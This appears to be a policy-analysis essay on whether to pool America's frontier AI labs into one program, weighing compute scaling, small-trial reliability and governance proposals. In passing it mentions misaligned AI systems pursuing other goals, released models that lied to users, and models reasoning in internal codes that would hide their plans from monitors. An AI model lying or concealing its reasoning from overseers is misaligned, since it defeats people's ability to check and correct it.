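| Warp Speed | Four vaccine platforms | Program leaders, then the FDA | After large trials, or never formally | At least $29.8 billion by September 2021 | Three authorized vaccines within ten months |
| Atlas and Titan | Two airframes and staging methods | Schriever, subject to yearly budgets | After both flew, when better missiles existed | $1.3 billion budgeted for ballistic missiles in fiscal 1958 | Both worked |
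| American power reactors | Light water, gas, heavy water, others | Navy, then utilities and the Atomic Energy Commission | Before reliable cost data existed | No single comparable figure | Light water dominated |
| Apollo | Three landing methods | NASA's leaders, after open debate | On paper, in 1962 | About $25 billion | Landing in 1969 |
| Soviet lunar program | Several bureaus' rockets and spacecraft | Party and ministry leaders | Piecemeal, from 1964 to 1974 | Uncertain, below Apollo's | No landing |

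These four cases help explain why a state director keeps alternatives alive, but they can't show how often directors do so, because they weren't chosen at random. All four are famous, three of them for success, and a random sample of state programs would include many that nobody remembers.

Programs could compare approaches fairly when their goals were testable. A large trial can show whether a vaccine prevents disease, and a test flight can show whether a missile reaches its target. Cheap electricity, the goal for power reactors, was just as measurable in principle, but reactors were ordered before it was measured. AI researchers can check whether a change to a recipe gives the same test score for less compute, but no agreed test exists for AGI. Warp Speed's managers got companies to measure success in the same way, while AI labs often choose their own tests and settings. A government could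 require common tests without merging the labs.

Cheap early trials helped only if they measured what mattered later. Laboratory and small human studies let Warp Speed pick promising candidates before it paid for trials with 30,000 people or more. Engineers could test missile engines on the ground. The Navy's reactor trials were also informative, but about submarines rather than later uses. Cheap early testing is the condition AI labs meet best, since they can run small experiments. But as with the reactors, a recipe that wins in small models may have been chosen for qualities that matter less in large ones.

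Separate budgets let work on several of the options continue. Convair paid to preserve the design behind Atlas, and Pfizer could proceed without a federal research contract. Work on the liquid-fuel reactor ended when its only large sponsor lost interest. The frontier labs have separate budgets now, and a merger would end that unless outsiders kept enough compute to continue. But separate budgets didn't preserve variety among the utilities, which all bought what looked cheapest that year. Most of today's labs build Transformers for similar reasons.

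A rule for ending projects was the rarest condition. Warp Speed came closest to having one, because the FDA would authorize a vaccine only with evidence from a large trial, but the government kept its orders for vaccines that remained unauthorized. Titan's opponents and defenders had not agreed on what result would settle their argument, so they repeated it with every budget. Today's labs don't have to compare results before dropping an approach, though investors and customers eventually force each of them to drop products that don't sell. A single program would lose that outside pressure, so it would need a substitute, such as an agreement at the start on what result would end a project and who would judge it.

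Deadlines pushed programs both to fund alternatives and to close them off. Urgency justified paying for Titan and for six vaccines, because a delay would have been worse than the expense of the spare projects. It also favored whatever design was closest to completion: Convair's airframe, the Navy's reactor, the landing method that needed the smallest rocket. AI has no date comparable to Kennedy's, but fear of rivals and of China creates similar pressure, and the most readily available design is a larger Transformer. Schriever dealt with this by giving Atlas the earliest date and Titan more time, so that Titan could take greater technical risks. A single AI program could copy him by giving one team a later deadline and a budget that the team with the earlier deadline couldn't take over when it fell behind.

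## Dividing a fixed stock of compute: one large run or several recipes

Schriever could pay for Titan without making Atlas a worse missile. The director of an AI program with a fixed stock of chips couldn't add a second model without weakening the first, because a language model improves with training compute and two teams can't use the same chip at once. Ten teams with a tenth of the chips each would all train weaker models than one team with all of them. The number of recipes worth training at full size therefore depends on how much of a model's performance comes from compute and how much from the recipe.

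### How much of performance comes from compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated this from 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most are open-weight models from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and the rest include closed models from other trackers. They calculated each model's training compute from its parameters and training tokens, with the formula given earlier. They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and corrected the scores for lucky guesses. Then they fitted this equation:

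ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + company effect + model effect

Here *y* is the score as a fraction. The left side, called the log-odds, is 0 at a score of 50% and rises without limit as the score approaches 100%. The period effect captures techniques that spread through the whole industry. The company effect captures what one developer does consistently better than others, known in the industry as its secret sauce. Ten large developers have their own company effects, and the equation groups the rest by size. The model effect is the remaining unexplained variation.

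They estimated *b* at 0.79, so ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. If a model trained on the chips of five equal labs scored 85%, the same recipe on one lab's chips would score about 77%. Dividing any of the other effects by *b* and raising 10 to the result converts it to a multiple of compute. By this measure, shared progress was equivalent to 7.5 times as much compute, so a model from the last period needed less than a seventh of the compute required for the same score in the first.

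How much compute matters depends on which models one compares. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in performance. Mertens and colleagues attribute 14% to 18% to company effects, although that share reaches 34% in some groups of models from the large developers. Nearly half of the variation is specific to individual models.

At the frontier, they attribute 80% to 90% of performance to compute, based on the best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters (77%), and the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (88%). Between the two, training compute grew about 5,000-fold and the score rose from 30% to 85%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. More compute alone would have added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and company effects 0.3. The change in model effects subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 was less efficient for an OpenAI model than Llama 2 was for a Meta model.

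Part of that loss may come from an overestimate of GPT-4.5's compute. OpenAI hasn't published the figure, so Mertens and colleagues used an estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI's cost estimate, described earlier, assumed at most 100,000 chips running for 165 days. At the peak speed Denain and Wu use for such chips, about 10^15 FLOP a second, that comes to at most 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, and they assume that real pre-training runs reach only 15% to 35% of peak speed. If the true figure was a tenth of the estimate, compute would have added 2.1 to the log-odds instead of 2.9, which is still most of the gain, so the main finding holds.

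Mertens and colleagues found that efficiency varied surprisingly widely even among models from the same company. After they removed the effects of compute, release period and company, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. On a test of difficult mathematics, the ratio was 186 to 1.

### An illustration with five equal labs

Suppose five labs have one unit of compute each. Pooling their chips allows a run at most five times as large. If the labs stay separate, each trains a model with its own recipe on one unit, and the best of the five models wins. Suppose also that the 41-fold gap measures differences between recipes, and that recipe efficiency is log-normal (its logarithm follows a bell curve).

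The base-10 logarithm of 41 is 1.61. The 10th and 90th percentiles of a bell curve are 2.56 standard deviations apart, so one standard deviation is 1.61 / 2.56, or 0.63. The best of five attempts averages 1.16 standard deviations above the middle, as in the earlier bell-curve example, and 10^(1.16 × 0.63) is about 5.4. The best of the five recipes therefore typically beats the median recipe by a factor of about 5.4, slightly more than the factor of 5 from pooling the chips behind one recipe chosen blindly.

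The factor of 5.4 is probably too high, so this near tie probably overstates the case for rivalry. Part of the 41-fold gap doesn't come from differences in recipe quality. Developers tune some versions of a model for special purposes, and those versions may do badly on a general exam even if they work well for their intended use. Some developers may also have trained specifically for the benchmark, which would fit the larger gap in mathematics. Errors in the compute figures also show up as differences in efficiency. If the true gap between recipes is tenfold, the best of five beats the median by a factor of only 2.8. The benefit also shrinks if the labs' recipes are similar. With a correlation of 0.75 between them, even the 41-fold gap gives a factor of only 2.3.

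The gap in efficiency also lies mostly within companies. By the published coefficients, the five leading American labs range from about 5 times as efficient as small developers on average (Meta) to about 13 times (xAI), less than a threefold difference between labs. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are so imprecise that chance could explain their entire advantage over small developers. If one company's own models differ far more than the company averages do, a merger wouldn't necessarily remove much variety, and a single program with several teams might produce a similar spread.

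The data are also old, ending in March 2025. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because they couldn't measure the compute these models use while answering. When they added the ten excluded models, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though compute remained the largest factor. Reasoning models now lead the field, so the balance between compute and recipe may have changed.

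### How much a merger could pool

Real labs have unequal amounts of compute, so pooling would multiply the largest lab's compute by much less than five. Epoch AI estimates each lab's compute use at the end of 2025 in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

| Lab | Estimate (millions of H100s) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
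| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The total is 6.1 million, about 3.5 times OpenAI's share and ten times xAI's. For OpenAI, a run 3.5 times as large would add about 0.43 to the log-odds, raising a score of 85% to about 90%. The gain may be smaller, because Mertens and colleagues found that extra compute raised scores only about 60% as much among the large developers' bigger models as in the full sample.

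About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to answering users' requests. A merged program that stopped serving customers could roughly double its research compute, but it would lose revenue that helps pay for the chips. A state could also take compute from outside the labs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and much else, so taking the American part would disrupt other businesses.

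The pooled chips would also differ in type and location. The labs use Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and Anthropic rents all three. Engineers would have to make one training run work across these different chips and sites, or leave some of the chips for experiments.

### What it costs to try a new idea

Testing an idea usually takes far less compute than training a frontier model, so a program can divide its early research among many teams without using much compute. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute used in the experiments that first introduced each one. Half would have been possible on hardware no more powerful than eight H100 chips, and half with no more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Nine needed negligible compute, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation,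 so nobody had to train a whole model to check the result.

The original Transformer experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Eight H100s running at a quarter of their peak speed could repeat them in under six hours. Meta's experiments on multi-token prediction, published in 2024, took nearly 10,000 times as much compute.

Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount required rose by a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 3.4. If the trend continued, the typical innovation of 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s. The largest labs' compute stocks have grown faster. OpenAI's quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and the half it used for research at the end of 2025 could run about 870 of these 1,000-H100 experiments at once.

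These figures leave out most of the compute that went into the research. Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers, which omits failures, early explorations, and many of the later tests of whether an idea still worked in a large model. He also excluded post-training and had no access to the closed labs' discoveries. In 2024, about nine-tenths of OpenAI's research and development compute went to work other than final training runs, which suggests how large the missing part may be.

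### Whether small trials predict large runs

A program can choose its recipe with little compute only if small models rank recipes in the same order as large ones. Some of the most important changes in the field's history don't fit that condition well. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained very small models with and without various innovations. Most changes saved less than a factor of two in compute, and the saving was about the same at every size they tested.

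The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the kind of recurrent network it replaced, grew with compute. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of quality and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate the advantage to a factor of 352 at the compute levels of 2023, far beyond the sizes they tested, and they warn that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. They attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could account for (on a logarithmic scale) to the Transformer and the revised scaling law, both of which help more as compute grows.

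A small trial would still have picked the Transformer over the LSTM, but it would have greatly understated how much the choice mattered. Other ideas could lose a small trial altogether. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) tested several techniques in two sizes of small model. Techniques expected to help at any size saved up to a factor of 3.5 in compute when combined. Techniques expected to help only with more compute made the smaller model worse and only matched the baseline in the larger one. The tests stopped before the size at which those techniques should start to win, so they are evidence that small trials can mislead, but not that the techniques work at scale.

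Gundlach and colleagues also found that improvements save less in combination than their separate gains predict. Multiplying the separate gains of the changes they tested predicted a 21.7-fold saving, but the combined changes gave only a 7.9-fold saving. The merged program in the earlier example combined ten secret improvements for a factor of 6.2. If those ten improvements overlapped to the same degree, the factor would be about 3.4.

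Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Small-Scale Experiments*, arguing that small trials often fail because researchers don't tune them enough. Researchers must choose settings such as the learning rate for every training run, and small models are very sensitive to these choices. They trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters, varying how many combinations of settings they tried at each size, and checked how well the results predicted the performance of models with up to 268 million. With four or 16 combinations per size, they saw no reliable relationship between size and performance. With 64 the relationship was visible, and with 256 it predicted the larger models' performance accurately.

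In one study, 7.9% of random settings came close to the best result in a model with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% in one with 134 million. Four random tries would find a good setting 28% of the time in the smaller model and 73% in the larger one. When a lab compares two ideas after four tries each, the result depends mostly on luck. Rivals who test the same idea separately may therefore be doing useful replication, since each probably tries different settings.

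A thorough search is practical with small models, because a model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one chip. Lourie and colleagues used their method to study where to place layer normalization in a Transformer, a question that took the field years to settle, and found that the now-standard placement works better as models grow. But their largest model was tiny compared with frontier models, and they warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate. They also studied changes to the model, not to its training data.

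Tests of data have a similar weakness. Companies often train small models on several mixtures of text to decide which to use for the full run, but the ranking can flip after a minor change in the training settings, according to *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025). The paper proposes a lower learning rate for the small runs and reports that, with this change, the results for 23 data recipes correlated strongly with those of fully tuned large runs.

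The evidence on whether post-training recipes carry over from small models to larger ones is mixed. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several data recipes from a model with 1.5 billion parameters on one with 7 billion. The same two recipes were best in both models, but in reverse order, and the recipes below them also changed places. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) is more discouraging. It compares nine combinations of settings across five model sizes for a method that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers. The best settings for a model with 0.6 billion parameters were also the best at 1.7 billion, but they were almost the worst at 4 billion.

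### Many small trials, then one large run

Small trials don't need to be very accurate to be worthwhile, because they use so little compute. Suppose the five labs' pooled program spends a tenth of its compute testing five independent recipes on small models, then trains the apparent winner with the rest. The table shows the typical effective compute of the best resulting model, where 1 is a single lab's compute used with a median recipe. The correlation measures how well the small trials predict a recipe's efficiency at full size.

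| Plan | 10-fold gap between recipes | 41-fold gap between recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate full runs, best one wins | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| One pooled run, recipe chosen blindly | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Trials, then one pooled run (correlation 0) | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Trials, then one pooled run (correlation 0.25) | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Trials, then one pooled run (correlation 0.5) | 7.6 | 10.4 |
| Trials, then one pooled run (correlation 1) | 12.8 | 24.3 |

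Even fairly poor trials beat both five separate runs and a blind choice. This is the strongest technical argument for pooling compute, but it assumes that the program starts with five recipes as different as those of five rivals. If its leaders allow only variations on their favorite, there is little to gain from choosing among them, and the result falls back toward 4.5.

Individual labs don't always put as much compute as they can into their largest run. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 while its stock of chips kept growing. OpenAI apparently thought that more experiments or post-training were worth more at that point than a bigger model.

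Because the ranking of recipes can change as models grow, a program should retest the best candidates at larger sizes before committing to one. For example, it could spend 5% of its compute on small trials of all five recipes and 10% on each of the two best at medium size, leaving 75% for the final run instead of 90%. With a 41-fold gap between recipes, the extra testing is worth the smaller final run if it raises the correlation from 0.5 to about 0.61. Medium-size trials also show whether a recipe's advantage grows with model size, which would have revealed the Transformer's real value.

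Any sequence of trials will drop an idea that looks bad until it is tried at very large scale, unless somebody believes in it enough to give it a big run despite poor small-scale results. Rival labs can do this now with their own chips. A single program could do it too, with only a small loss in its main model's performance, because performance rises only with the logarithm of compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that reserving a fifth of the compute for a second recipe would lower the main model's score from 85% to about 84%. The second recipe would have a quarter of the main run's compute, so it would need to be four times as efficient to match the main model.

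## Arrangements between open rivalry and a single program

A merged program would fund a second recipe only if its director wanted to. People debating a merger care more about who should decide and how fast AI should advance than about how many recipes the program would try. Some have proposed pooling part of the labs' work and keeping the rest separate.

### The strongest case for merging

The best argument for a single program is that separate labs can't stop for long without being overtaken. Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that competition could push all the labs to race on, and that at least some would neglect safety. He thinks the West may want to "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems, which the labs could only do together. If the leading American lab is two months ahead of the next one and nine months ahead of the best Chinese lab, it can pause for two months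 before a rival passes it, while a merged program could pause for nine.

A law that halted all the American labs at once would provide the same nine months, but Aschenbrenner doubts that regulation could work fast enough. He expects a year in which the situation changes every week and officials have to make life-or-death decisions from ambiguous data, which he compares to fighting a war. He thinks this calls for a government chain of command, because courts, constitutions and military norms have kept such power in check for centuries. He adds that the AI labs' special governance structures collapsed at their first test, apparently referring to OpenAI's board, whose dismissal of Altman in 2023 lasted less than a week.

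The risk of theft strengthens his argument. If China can steal a careful lab's model weights, the public depends on China's precautions instead of the lab's. *America's Superintelligence Project* claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the frontier labs, though outsiders can't check this. Even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay about the dangers of a single successful project, grants that separate developers may find it harder to coordinate on high safety standards.

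Under this argument, a merged program only has to be good enough at research to stay ahead while it waits, even if separate labs would be better at it. Aschenbrenner also doesn't want the government to control every use of the technology. He expects private companies to develop civilian uses once the initial danger has passed, as Boeing did when it used its bomber technology in the 707 airliner.

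Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published a multinational version of the argument in *An international project to develop AGI*. The note proposes that a coalition of democracies hold at least a short-term monopoly on developing AGI, so that it could pause development for a few months at a time. The coalition would also make it harder for any one country to control the result. The note supports the idea only tentatively, and its author has since become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI safe.

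### Whether a merger would slow research

Two other Forethought researchers, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, lean against merging in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They give pooled compute as the one reason a merged American program might be faster. The reasons they give that it might be slower are bureaucracy, less innovation from fewer projects, and Chinese attempts to hold the program back, for example by blockading Taiwan, where factories make most advanced chips. They call the net effect on speed unclear and don't try to measure any of these factors.

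They also question Aschenbrenner's main point, because China might respond by merging its own labs, and the American lead could then shrink even if the merged program were faster. A program founded to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause. Their best guess is that merging would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power rather than because it would reduce innovation. They present all this as a rough note and think that designing either arrangement well matters more than choosing between them.

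*Should there be just one western AGI project?* takes a less certain position than some of its readers. In the forum discussion of the essay, one commenter wrote that centralizing would probably slow progress massively, a view that another commenter attributed to the researcher John Wentworth. Asked about the Manhattan Project, the first commenter replied that practically nobody in the West had been working on a bomb before it began, so it sped things up by starting the work, not by merging it. This is overstated, since American and British scientists had already begun, though with far less money.

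The commenter's example is nuclear fusion, where many groups were trying different designs in the 1960s. One faction then argued from scaling laws that governments should build one very large tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that confines hot gas with magnets, instead of many small devices. That faction won most of the government funding for about half a century, and the commenter thinks much better designs may have gone undiscovered as a result. Another participant replied that fusion had to wait for better magnets, materials and electronics, so the difficulty more likely caused the centralization than resulted from it. A third estimated from Wikipedia that about half of today's fusion companies use 1960s designs other than the tokamak, and argued that someone could have pursued these much earlier.

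No company sells fusion power yet, so nobody knows whether the neglected designs were better. But the argument for the giant tokamak is much like the argument for putting every GPU behind one larger Transformer. In both cases, a reliable trend for one design can make it look wasteful to study designs whose trends nobody has measured.

Another reader of the essay worried that a single project would probably be run less well than the best of several competitors. An AI project's speed depends on thousands of small decisions, such as whom to hire, how to debug a training run and which internal tools to build, so a badly run organization with ten times the budget might make less progress than a well-run one. This objection assumes that a merged program would get average managers. A government could put the best lab's managers in charge, but they would have to run a much larger organization, and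 officials would have to know which lab was best run. After the merger, officials would have no rival American lab to compare the program with.

### Why more attempts can be worse

The case for parallel work in earlier sections assumes that delay is harmful. If an early success might be unsafe, some delay is beneficial, and extra attempts can do more harm than good.

In the earlier race example, a lab working alone needs two years on average. If governments and safety researchers need one year to prepare, a single lab would succeed before they are ready 39% of the time. With five such labs, at least one would succeed too early 92% of the time. Merging the five would lower that risk only if the program's director chose to wait or bureaucracy slowed the work, because a merged program as fast as the five labs together would succeed too early just as often. People who fear a rapid advance would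 therefore count that slowdown, which is Wentworth's objection to a merger, as a reason to support one.

A commenter in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* makes a related argument that doesn't depend on timing. He compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains both aligned systems, which do what people intend, and misaligned ones, which pursue other goals. More projects mean more draws. If each project has a 5% chance of producing a misaligned system, the chance of at least one is 14% with three projects and 23% with five. He believes attackers have the advantage over defenders, so an aligned system built three months earlier would offer little protection. He would build slowly, inspect each system, and use the aligned ones for safety research before building another.

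Hadshar replied that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment, and that she worries more about one misaligned system without equals than about misaligned systems that exist alongside powerful aligned ones. Davidson argued that a single responsible lab could make the others safer by sharing a method for aligning powerful systems or by producing convincing evidence that normal training makes AI seek power. The commenter doubted that companies would give such valuable knowledge to competitors.

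With two projects, this disagreement depends on *r*, the probability that the world avoids disaster if only one of them builds an aligned system. Suppose each project independently has a chance *a* of building one, and that the world avoids disaster if both succeed but not if neither does. Two projects then avoid disaster with probability *a*² + 2*a*(1 − *a*)*r*, while a single project does so with probability *a*. Two are better whenever *r* is above one half, whatever the value of *a*. If *a* is 40%, two projects avoid disaster 52% of the time when *r* is 75%, but only 28% when *r* is 25%. Correlation between the projects doesn't change the threshold, but it makes a single success less likely, so the number of projects matters less.

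The formula assumes that two competing labs are each as careful as a single lab would be. If racing lowered each lab's chance of building an aligned system from 40% to 30%, two labs with *r* at 75% would avoid disaster 40.5% of the time, compared with 40% for a single careful project. Davidson also expects *r* to change. He thinks one good lab outweighs a bad one by a large margin at today's level of capability, but that this could reverse once AI can design weapons that could end the world. After hearing more about race dynamics, he wrote that two projects were probably better than one, but also better than six.

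Security is another reason to prefer fewer projects. The same commenter supposes that hackers would have a 50% chance of stealing from a single project, but only a 33% chance with each of three, because they would have to divide their effort. They would still have a 70% chance of stealing from at least one of the three. These numbers are invented, and Hadshar expects that the government could strongly protect two to five projects.

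### Rivals as inspectors

Competing labs can also make AI safer. Forethought points out that they have reason to scrutinize each other's systems, publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference. With a single project, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice if its leaders had secretly trained a model to serve their own interests.

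Secrecy prevents much of this scrutiny today. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the problem from inside METR, which evaluates the dangers of AI models and worked on a report about the risk of losing control of AI at several companies. METR had to justify each question in advance, so it couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. For months, only a small group at METR could see and discuss all the answers. A rival lab has even less access, since it can test a competitor's released models but not inspect how the competitor trained them.

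Customers haven't enforced safety very strictly either. After OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, the commenter who made the urn argument noted that people, himself included, had switched to more capable models that blatantly lied to them. Davidson agreed this was some evidence against relying on customers, but he didn't expect a typical government-led project to do much better.

### Designs that pool part of the work

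Labs can reduce duplicated work without merging all their research. The arrangements below differ in which work they combine and in who can still pursue an unpopular idea.

| Design | Work that happens only once | Variety that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Competing teams in one program | Tools, data and any experiments the teams share | Approaches the director keeps funding |
| One pre-training project | Large pre-training runs and the experiments behind them | Post-training and products at several companies |
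| State contracts to several labs | Little, unless the contracts require sharing | The labs' own recipes and budgets |
| Open research by separate companies | Most experiments, including failures | Each company's decisions and budget |

Competing teams inside one program would save the most, but their independence would depend on their director. Control of the chips could protect that independence. According to a participant in the discussion of Forethought's essay, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has proposed a coalition that develops several AGIs in a coordinated way, with simultaneous training runs on separate clusters. Forethought considers a variant of its multinational project in which each founding country owns a fixed share of the GPUs and can destroy them if the others break the agreement. This is meant to prevent abuse, but it could also let a country keep a second team working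 on an approach the majority disliked.

### One pre-training project, several companies

Davidson has suggested limiting a single project to pre-training, tests for catastrophic risks, and the post-training needed for that work and for AI research. Nobody else in the West could increase the effective compute used in pre-training. More than five companies would adapt the project's models, build products and compete to sell them. The project could not sell to the public or spend money on lobbying, so it would have less power than a full merger would.

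If pre-training work took half of the research compute at five equal labs, doing it once for all of them would save 40% of the total. The companies would also learn from their customers, which a program on a secure site could not easily do. Sharing this work would remove little variety in architecture, since the labs' architectures are already similar, but perhaps much more in the data they keep secret.

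Every company would start from the same model, so a flaw in its pre-training would reach all their products, and competing on post-training might not correct it. LeCun's world models need a different kind of pre-training, so work on them could continue only at a scale the rules still allowed outsiders. The companies might also start racing on post-training, which produced much of the recent progress in reasoning. Davidson concedes that nobody has yet shown how to keep such a project within its limits.

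### Contracts and rules for separate labs

State contracts would keep the labs separate and could fund approaches that companies neglect. Milestones would reduce the cost by letting the state stop weak projects early, as Nelson recommended. If the early stage of each approach costs 1 and completing it costs another 10, funding five approaches to the end would cost 55, while starting five and completing only the two that do best at the milestone would cost 25. Any duplication between the labs would remain unless the contracts made them share results.

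The milestones would have to suit different approaches. A contract could ask a language-model lab to reach the same test score with half the compute, but a world model for robots would fail that milestone even if it worked well. A modest contract would also have more influence on a startup than on a richer frontier lab.

Forethought's proposed multinational project would combine contracts with a monopoly. It would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and pay for much larger training runs, and its members would ban unapproved runs above 10^27 FLOP anywhere else. That limit is within the range of estimates for GPT-4.5's training compute and about 25 million times the compute of the original Transformer experiments. Outsiders could therefore test almost any new idea, but they would need permission to try it at the largest scale.

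Choosing a contractor would require two-thirds of the votes, weighted by each country's investment, and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founding countries. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, this would be a committee with a high threshold for approval. It would protect against a reckless choice, but an unusual lab would find it much harder to win over six governments than one investor. If the project hired only one company, the result would be close to a full merger.

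Governments could also regulate the labs without paying them. Forethought suggests requiring the leading lab to sell the weights of models trained with a tenth of its best model's effective compute. By Mertens and colleagues' estimates, if the best model scored 85% on their exam, rivals could start from a model that scored about 72%. Rivals would save part of the cost of catching up and could keep competing, but their models would share the leader's blind spots.

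Another rule would require a central body to approve the training of much more capable models. This would save little research money, and every lab could still choose its own approach to models that do not need approval. The commenter with the urn argument thinks such extensive control already amounts to centralization. Davidson uses the word only for a single project that does all the pre-training, because only that gives one organization sole control of the technology. The difference also matters for research, because a regulator that can block a training run cannot order a lab to use a particular recipe.

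### Open research among rivals

Publishing the research is the most radical way to end secret duplication. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its scenario *AI 2027*, proposed a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until about 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that under the deal, several companies in several countries would continue to develop AI slowly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the plan, said the companies should be open about "everything but the model weights". *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* adds that the plan would let the companies reach comparable levels of capability.

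Under the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, several companies would keep their own datacenters on shared campuses, where American and Chinese auditors would ensure that each company logged its research. Code, prompts and records of experiments would be available to anyone who requested them. Outsiders could buy time on the chips and run experiments on the latest models. The models' weights, much of the training data and some settings would stay hidden.

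Such a system would reveal failed experiments and let the companies run common experiments only once, which would save between 7% and 36% of the research compute in the earlier example of five labs. Some duplication would continue because much of the data would remain private. The AI Futures Project very roughly guesses that 67% of progress in algorithms would leak to secret projects under full openness, 47% if researchers worked inside a guarded site but could come and go, and 14% if they couldn't leave or communicate at all. The last arrangement resembles the program Aschenbrenner wants, and its secrecy would also shut out independent critics.

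If companies had to share new methods with their rivals at once, each would still have its own budget and could back its own approach, but it would have less reason to try something different. The AI Futures Project gives the example of models that reason in internal codes instead of readable text, which would make their plans harder to monitor. A company that developed such a method would gain little, because its rivals would have it too. The project counts this as an advantage because it discourages a dangerous race. The same rule would also discourage investment in safe but unusual approaches, and a government that wanted more of those would have to pay for them.

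Openness would also let rival labs inspect each other's work. Planned Obsolescence argues that researchers at competing companies have perhaps the most relevant expertise and the best incentives to expose bad practice. But the *AI 2040 transparency plan* warns that rivals share an interest in avoiding industry-wide rules, which is one reason it wants the public to see the research too. Companies would lose most of the value of their secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Planned Obsolescence therefore expects a more limited system of outside audits.

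Labs could share only their failed experiments, which would expose less of what makes their models better. The reports would have to include the settings each lab tried. Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of being good, and a test can show that it is good only if the lab finds a good setting. Four tries find one 28% of the time, as with the small models of Lourie and colleagues. One failed test then lowers the chance that the idea is good to 42%, and five labs that each failed in secret would all be left with that estimate. If they pooled their results, and each had tried different settings, the estimate would fall to 16%. Reporting a failure helps a lab's rivals more than the lab itself, though, so the exchange would probably have to limit access to contributors.
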